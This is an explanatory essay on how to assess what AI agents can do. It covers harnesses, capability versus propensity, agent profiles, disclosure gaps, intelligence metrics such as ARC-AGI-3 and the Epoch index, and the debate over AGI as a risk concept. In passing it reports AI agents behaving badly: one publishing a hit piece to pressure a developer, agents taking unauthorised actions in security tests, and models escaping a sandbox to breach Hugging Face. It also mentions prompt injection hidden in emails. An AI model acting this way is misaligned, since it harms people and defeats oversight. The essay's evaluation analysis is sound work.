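# Assessing what AI agents can do, with or without the idea of general intelligence

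## What an action-taking AI system is and what assessing its capability means

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an artificial intelligence model to work through a task over many steps, with tools that let it change things outside the conversation, such as files, web pages, bookings and bank balances. A chatbot returns text and leaves any action to the reader. The concept of an agent is much older than today's AI products. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. That definition includes thermostats, and most later writers have used stricter ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions, all of which describe a system that acts without step-by-step direction, has some effect on its surroundings and pursues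 a goal.

Before a company or hospital gives an agent access to anything important, someone has to judge what it can do and what could go wrong. Some assessors ask how intelligent the system is overall, while others ask which specific things testers have seen it do and under what conditions. These approaches can lead to different conclusions, partly because of how agents work.

### The agent loop

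A current AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the harness's parts as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Suppose a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this example,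 the first call might be a command to print the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model can now use the file's contents and may produce another call to edit the file. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no tool call.

A single request can take hundreds of these passes, and each one lengthens the prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a compressed version and continues from that. Errors also carry forward, because a misreading at the third step becomes part of the input to the fourth.

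The closing message may be the least important thing an agent produces. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by reporting that it has booked a flight. Whether it succeeded depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Testing the model or testing the system

Anthropic points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. Permissions are part of the tested system too. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but according to Bolin the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Two people with the same version of Codex and the same model can therefore have systems with quite different access.

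Changing the model also matters. A harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic warns that these become outdated as models improve. A company that puts a stronger model into an old harness has, in effect, a new system with guardrails designed for a weaker model.

Often no single party can see the whole system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. OpenAI provides the models, HubSpot provides the platform, and the customer fills in the templates and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour. The index warns that buyers and regulators who rely only on documents about the model may be falsely reassured.

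There is still a good practical case for testing models. Nearly all thirty agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few models underlie most of the market, and Staufer and colleagues grant that this lets evaluators concentrate their effort. What a model has learned about, say, breaking into computers is also present in every product built on it. The number of possible harnesses and permission settings, by contrast, has no practical limit. A model test is probably the right place to look for abilities that would worry people in any product, but it cannot show whether a given company's agent is safe with that company's payment system.

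### Intelligence, capability, propensity, reliability, risk

General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn well across a wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions when someone uses it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines capabilities by what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, failing a test does not prove that a system lacks a capability, because it may have performed below its ability. Testers call getting a system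 to perform at its best "elicitation".

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The two behave differently even on paper. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model in test theory, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. With a tendency such as caution, too much can be as bad as too little. So they multiply two curves, one rising at a lower limit l and one falling at an upper limit u:

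P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10. Both earn less on average than they would with the 50% chance of $30, even though they can do the arithmetic.

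Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Estimates from one set of questions predicted the models' behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers had induced the tendencies themselves and kept their questions easy so that ability would not affect the answers. The result is therefore good evidence that capability and propensity are separable, but weaker evidence of how an agent behaves in an office when nobody has induced a tendency in it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) adds more tendencies to the original four.

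Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions. Anthropic calculates that an agent that completes a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Bengio and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

A company might deploy one model in two ways. At first, its accounts department uses the model as a chat assistant. Staff paste in invoices, the model drafts replies and works out what the company owes, and a clerk makes the payment. Later, the company connects the same model to its email, payment system and servers, and lets it handle invoices from arrival to payment.

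The model is the same, so its general intelligence has not changed, but the system is much more capable because it can now move money and delete files. If the model misreads one invoice in 200 and the company receives 2,000 a month, it makes about ten mistakes a month in either deployment. In the first, a clerk has a chance to catch each one. In the second, the wrong payments leave the account unless another check stops them. Attackers also gain a way to misuse the system by hiding instructions in an email the agent will process, a technique known as prompt injection.

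Propensity also matters more in the second deployment. A model that tends to look for a way around whatever blocks its task will make an over-eager suggestion in a chat window, but with server access it might use a password it found in somebody's file. Free Malaysia Today reported a similar case in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, complained that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to a shared project. A person claiming to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects. Writing a nasty blog post takes little ability, but the agent also needed somewhere to publish it and a tendency to use such tactics.

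An August 2026 Indian Express article on unauthorised actions by agents during security tests distinguishes capability failures, where a system cannot complete its task, from alignment failures, where it pursues the task in violation of its intended constraints. A more capable model should have fewer capability failures but not necessarily fewer alignment failures, and its greater skill may make each alignment failure more serious.

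### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose profiling agents on four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.3 the system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person keeps oversight in the rest. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment. Its grade depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts, so slight influence over physical objects and moderate influence exercised through people both rank E.3. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through many subgoals that the agent must balance and order (GC.4), to goals of the agent's own making. Generality runs from one task, such as a board game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

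They graded several systems themselves, including a 2024 Claude model with tools and Waymo's self-driving car. We can add two products current in 2026: Codex, and Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. The grades for these two are estimates based on what Bolin and Staufer and colleagues report.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
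| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Codex (estimate) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Perplexity Comet (estimate) | A.4 | E.3 | GC.3 to GC.4 | G.3 |

Codex gets A.3 because its harness includes instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. A user who loosens that setting raises the grade without changing the model. Comet gets A.4 because the user cannot easily intervene between giving it instructions and the end of the task. Both work across several kinds of task, so generality does not distinguish them. The Waymo is the only one of the four systems that can hit a person, but a ranking by generality alone would put it last.

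The efficacy scale fits software agents badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between simulated environments, those the agent can influence only through human intermediaries, and physical ones. An agent that wires money or wipes a live database does so without a human intermediary or handling a physical object, yet the damage may be hard to undo. A rating of E.3 could well be too low for such an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their matrix initial guidance and expect its weightings to need adjustment.

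Generality still matters in the profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that general agents can carry risks from one field into another and behave unexpectedly in settings nobody planned for, whereas a specialised agent's failures tend to stay in its own field. Assessors therefore have more to check when an agent is more general.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of public information about each of thirty agents, as of 31 December 2025. They required the agents to be general, so they left out any that serve only one field. Even so, the agents' autonomy ranged across all five levels of the scale they used, from products where the user directs each move to products where the user only watches.

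The developers of 25 of the thirty agents disclosed no internal safety results. The team found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found such testing documented only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Nine of the thirty had reported scores on capability benchmarks, but only four had a system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests) that covered the agent as well as the underlying model. The team found no agent-specific safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark result for Comet, which was at the top of the autonomy range.

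These figures measure what developers disclosed. The team ran no tests of its own, and developers may have unpublished results. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries; 23% responded in some form, and four made substantive comments. Even so, a buyer choosing among these products at the end of 2025 would mostly have had to infer a system's safety from documents about its model, if any existed.

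Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it is allowed to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. An assessor has limited time and, as the Index shows, limited information, so cannot examine everything at once. Should a risk assessment start with how generally intelligent the system is, or with what this particular system, given its tools and permissions, can do, tends to do and does dependably?

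## How general intelligence is measured in machines

The usual method of measuring general intelligence in people does not work for machines. An IQ score compares a person with a population. Testers set the average at 100, and the score shows how far above or below it someone falls. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that machines have no stable population to compare against, since some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. Researchers have tried several replacements, which can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

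### Averaging over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could apply equally to a person, a fly or a chess program. In words, theirs is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward stays finite. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print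 it, whereas a long random string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts for about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Weighting by simplicity gives higher scores to agents that guess 10.

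Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very badly on this measure because it can only play chess, and chess carries little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually picks the action with the best record.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they describe the original as "only asymptotically computable" and concede that building a test from it is not straightforward.

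The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. A more practical difficulty in assessing commercial agents is that a hospital or a payment system takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so performance there would barely affect the score.

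### Learning efficiency and games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to measure a machine's intelligence by testing its skill, because developers who know the task in advance can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, measured over a stated range of tasks and adjusted for how much each task differs from what the system has already encountered. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a game equally well, but one needs ten practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

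Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because, he argues, human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet therefore wants tests that compare machines with people on tasks people can do, and that assume only the knowledge humans seem to have from birth: that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and some basic number and geometry.

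The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests on this principle. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version made up of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. An agent has to explore, work out how the pieces behave, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it.

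For each level the agent completes, the score is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h the number taken by a human of roughly middling performance among those who finished the level. The ratio h/a cannot count for more than 1.15. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% for that level, and one that takes twice as many as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the fifth 5/15. An agent that clears three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%.

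The foundation reports that humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public try each one, and the foundation keeps a game if at least two of them finish it, so a typical person may not be able to solve every game.

In March 2026 the leading models scored 0.50% or less: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation stops an agent after about five times as many actions as a human takes, so an agent that cleared every level just within that limit would score around 4%. Even Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed to clear levels worth roughly seven-eighths of the marks. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% through the standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness.

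The official rankings exclude harnesses built for these games. In one trial, such a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that scores achieved with a tailored harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of its builders. Excluding these harnesses is reasonable when testing a model's general intelligence, but not when assessing a whole agent.

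Novelty is also hard to preserve. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on the older grid puzzles, the model used the correct code for translating numbers into colours, although the prompt neither included the code nor named the test. The foundation took this as evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. It now keeps 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games private.

The games leave out most of what people pay agents to do, including anything that involves language or specialist knowledge. The score also measures efficiency narrowly, counting an agent's moves but not the computing it does between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

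### Comparing machines with people

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a grid to classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the levels of driving automation.

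In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the performance levels, a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Systems can be narrow or general at each level. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso, whereas the general systems of 2024 had only reached "Emerging", the level below Competent.

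Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI used as a tool to AI acting on its own as an agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to grant. The invoice model from the previous section would be in the same square of the grid in both deployments, and only its autonomy would differ.

The grid is coarser than it looks because it divides generality into only two categories. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, this objection led Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to use a graded scale. A performance level also means little until someone chooses the tasks and tests enough people on them. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of human cognition and argues that existing benchmarks neither cover its full breadth nor offer robust comparisons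 with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already specified a set of tasks. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

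| Ability | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
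| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero on storing new memories. Developers work around that weakness by putting long records into the prompt, as Codex's harness does, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient substitute that fails on work lasting days or weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", which they argue can make a system seem more general than it is.

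Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would get nine points for it even if it could remember nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely impaired. Adding up points does not show how much a weak ability limits the whole system. If the score were that of the weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

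Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, is one of the paper's 33 co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues state reservations about more than the weights. The sample tasks are in English and reflect particular cultures, physical skills do not count, and grading requires judgement, so two people could score the same model differently. They also define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. On their account, a model that scores well below 100 could therefore still have a dangerous specific ability.

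### One number from many benchmarks

Statistical indices start from results that already exist. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, usually has a short useful life. Early models all fail it, and a few years later the best models all get nearly full marks. Comparing models released years apart is therefore difficult, because they have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It assumes that

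score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. This is the test-theory formula from the previous section, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with α as the slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have α = 1, and we set Easy's difficulty at 0. Model X scores 73% on Easy. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, X's capability is 1. X also scores 50% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty must be 1. Model Y has taken only Hard and scores 73%. That puts Y one unit above Hard's difficulty, so its capability is 2. Because X took both benchmarks, we can estimate that Y would score σ(2), or about 88%, on Easy.

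No set of numbers fits real data perfectly, so a computer looks for the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model that had taken three or fewer benchmarks. Because only relative positions matter, they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at zero. The public index uses a different scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

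According to Epoch AI, the best score on that scale has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Small differences in score mean little. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1, but Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the other two scores.

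An index inherits the biases of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only part of economically useful work. Their index does not account for price or speed. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index. *Frontier Lag* notes that when a model has several results on the same benchmark, for example from different amounts of thinking time, the index uses the highest. The index is therefore closer to a measure of a model's best performance than of its usual performance.

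Epoch's index also doesn't use people as a reference point, which partly explains why its results can differ so much from those of ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 games but 155 on Epoch's index, five points above GPT-5.

### Is there a common factor?

A single number would be a poor summary of models' abilities if those that did well on one benchmark did no better than others on the next. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on quite different ones, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Across sets of human tests, one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

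AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, not far below the 0.79 within categories. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number for each model explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted the numbers to those same scores, so the numbers would probably explain somewhat less of the variation in new ones.

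Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the dominant dimension from benchmark scores and finds a second one, which it names after Anthropic's Claude models. Relative to its overall level, a model high in "Claudiness" is strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues saw signs of this on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where several Claude models did worse than the index predicted and Gemini models did better.

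Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog explains this partly by the need for a set of tests diverse enough to cover most relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for humans.

Another reason for caution about the high correlations is that some of the common factor in AI is probably just the date of release. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks spanning long periods will show stronger correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, if a school gave reading and long-jump tests to children aged from five to fifteen, the results would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, but we would learn little about whether the best readers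 in a single class can jump well. This problem matters more for choosing between two models released in the same month than for tracking progress over years.

Chollet grants that a general factor exists in people but questions how general it is. Physical fitness is a similar idea. It is useful, and results in running, swimming and basketball would correlate, but no athlete could cope on the surface of Venus. By the same reasoning, a common factor in benchmark scores is evidence about tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Whether it extends to paid work is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

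### Two indices and one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and two of the best-known indices gave buyers conflicting impressions of it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines results from several evaluations. Its launch summary, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, said Astra performed similarly on that index to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record on Epoch's index. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 lists its score as 169, about eight points above Sol's at the start of September, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace. The comparison is approximate because Epoch updates the index as new results come in.

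The disagreement over whether Astra had improved on Sol was brief. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points, six more than Sol and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. By November its page *GPT-6 Astra* showed the same model at 57. OpenAI's prices had not changed, but the average cost of running Astra on a task in the index had risen from $3.26 to $6.24. The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

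The September breakdown shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 40% for Sol. When the models lacked the right answer, Astra gave a false one 51% of the time, against 92% for Sol. But Astra fell by about 45 points on GDPval-AA, a rating based on tasks from 44 occupations. An index weighted mostly toward those tasks could have ranked Astra below the model it replaced.

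Users can also choose Astra's effort setting for a task. On the November version of the index, Astra scored 57 at the maximum setting and 43 at the lowest. That gap is wider than the gap between Astra and Sol in September. A company that chooses the low setting to save money is unlikely to get the performance reflected in the headline score.

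## The argument over which to use for judging risk

People who would judge AI systems by their specific capabilities and people who would judge them by their general intelligence both want to catch dangerous systems before they do harm. They disagree about what an assessor should look at. The argument for capabilities runs roughly like this:

1. An assessor should look for something that tests can detect and that points to a particular precaution.
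2. General intelligence is a poor candidate. People disagree about what it is, and knowing that a system has a lot of it does not tell anyone which precaution to take.
3. Specific capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, do better on both counts.
4. Risk assessments should therefore rest on specific capabilities.

The argument for general intelligence has different premises:

1. The abilities that could make an AI system dangerous mostly improve together.
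2. Nobody can list all of them in advance, or all the ways a system might combine them.
3. The gravest harm people worry about, losing control of AI systems altogether, would take many abilities at once.
4. An assessor who only works through a list will therefore miss some dangers, possibly including the worst.

Someone could accept all six premises and conclude that assessors should do some of each. In practice, people dispute most of them.

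### The word "intelligence"

Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks would replace the word "intelligence" with "capabilities" or "competence" when discussing those risks. People often associate intelligence with being conscious, being alive or having emotions, so a discussion of risk can easily turn into one about whether machines have inner lives. A program that empties a bank account does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. The word also makes it easy to keep raising the standard, because once a machine can do something, people may decide that the task never required real understanding. And it makes most people think of a brilliant mathematician before a brilliant politician, although an AI system that is good at manipulating people is probably more dangerous than one that is only good at maths.

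*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a podcast debate on the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell argued for the motion and Mitchell against it, and the two computer scientists spent a significant part of the debate on what "intelligence" means. Mitchell argued that no machine deserves to be called truly intelligent unless it can work out what people intend from incomplete instructions.

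Even if Mitchell is right about the word, a machine that does not deserve it could still do a lot of damage. A machine that understands people may not be much safer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) expects capable systems to understand perfectly well what people want, but thinks it will be difficult to get them to pursue it.

Vague terms also weaken the case for worrying. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks that most arguments for existential accidents rely on fuzzy concepts such as general intelligence and on toy thought experiments. He doubts that these arguments are strong evidence.

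But talking only about capabilities can make each one look like something developers could choose to leave out. Someone told that the danger is an AI system that is very good at deception may reasonably ask why anyone would build one. Developers could do so without intending to, because a model that predicts what people believe and writes persuasively already has much of what it needs to deceive them. Similarly, a chess program can learn to use feints simply by getting better at chess. Phrases like "general problem-solving ability" make it clearer why these abilities tend to arrive together. They also exclude capabilities that most of these arguments aren't about, such as the strength of a robot's arm.

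Those who prefer "capabilities" can reply that they accept the term "general capabilities". Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which works equally well as a definition of general capability. Part of this dispute is therefore only about wording, and changing the word does not settle whether an assessor should care about breadth.

### AGI as a milestone

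Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. In the early 2000s, each AI system could do one thing, such as filtering spam or detecting credit card fraud, and "AGI" was a handy name for something much broader. The exact definition hardly mattered. It might never have mattered if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, because the first system to meet one definition would have met the others at about the same time.

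AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and zero for storing new memories. A system this uneven can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Toner points out that serious people have declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

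*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, shows how much definitions can matter. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress since the survey may have made both dates too late, but a gap of 69 years is striking for two milestones that sound so similar. Sarma and colleagues also warn that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

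Toner advises naming the milestone that matters and saying why. Full automation of AI research could lead to very rapid further progress. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. AI that no longer needed humans to supply its energy and chips could keep operating without us. These milestones are much clearer than "AGI", but not all of them are narrow. Adaptability is close to what Chollet means by general intelligence, and a self-sufficient AI would need a great many skills. Toner therefore makes a good case against the label, but a weaker one against measuring breadth.

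In May 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They compare AGI with the Manhattan Project's goal of building a nuclear weapon. An explosion is impossible to miss and has immediate effects, whereas they expect AGI to have neither property. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and reject all of them:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this depends on society as much as on the system. An AI cannot replace a medical researcher unless people let it run experiments on patients, however clever it is.
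- **Internal workings.** Some researchers want to know whether a system truly understands or reasons as people do. Nobody has found a good way to check, and systems have passed behavioural tests such as the Turing test without having the internals that the tests were meant to detect.
- **Performance on tests.** Developers can train systems to beat a benchmark without making them useful in the real world.

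The earlier term "prepotent AI" has the same difficulty as definitions based on effects. The researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger use it instead of "generally intelligent AI", and jbkjr (2020) welcomed it in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. It roughly means AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. People do fear such AI, but an assessor would want to identify it before it transformed the world.

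Kapoor and Narayanan make a distinction that matters particularly for agents, between capability (the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly) and power (the ability to change the environment). In their view, capability belongs to the system, but people decide how much power to give it. They therefore reject the idea that AI development has a critical point beyond which humans cannot stay in control.

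The distinction fits the invoice-handling model from the first section, which became more dangerous when the company connected it to the payment system. It fits less well when a system can break into computers, because it may gain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The models used their capabilities to gain more power than OpenAI had decided to give them. Kapoor and Narayanan may be right to expect that businesses will have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, but this breach happened during testing, before any customer had deployed the models.

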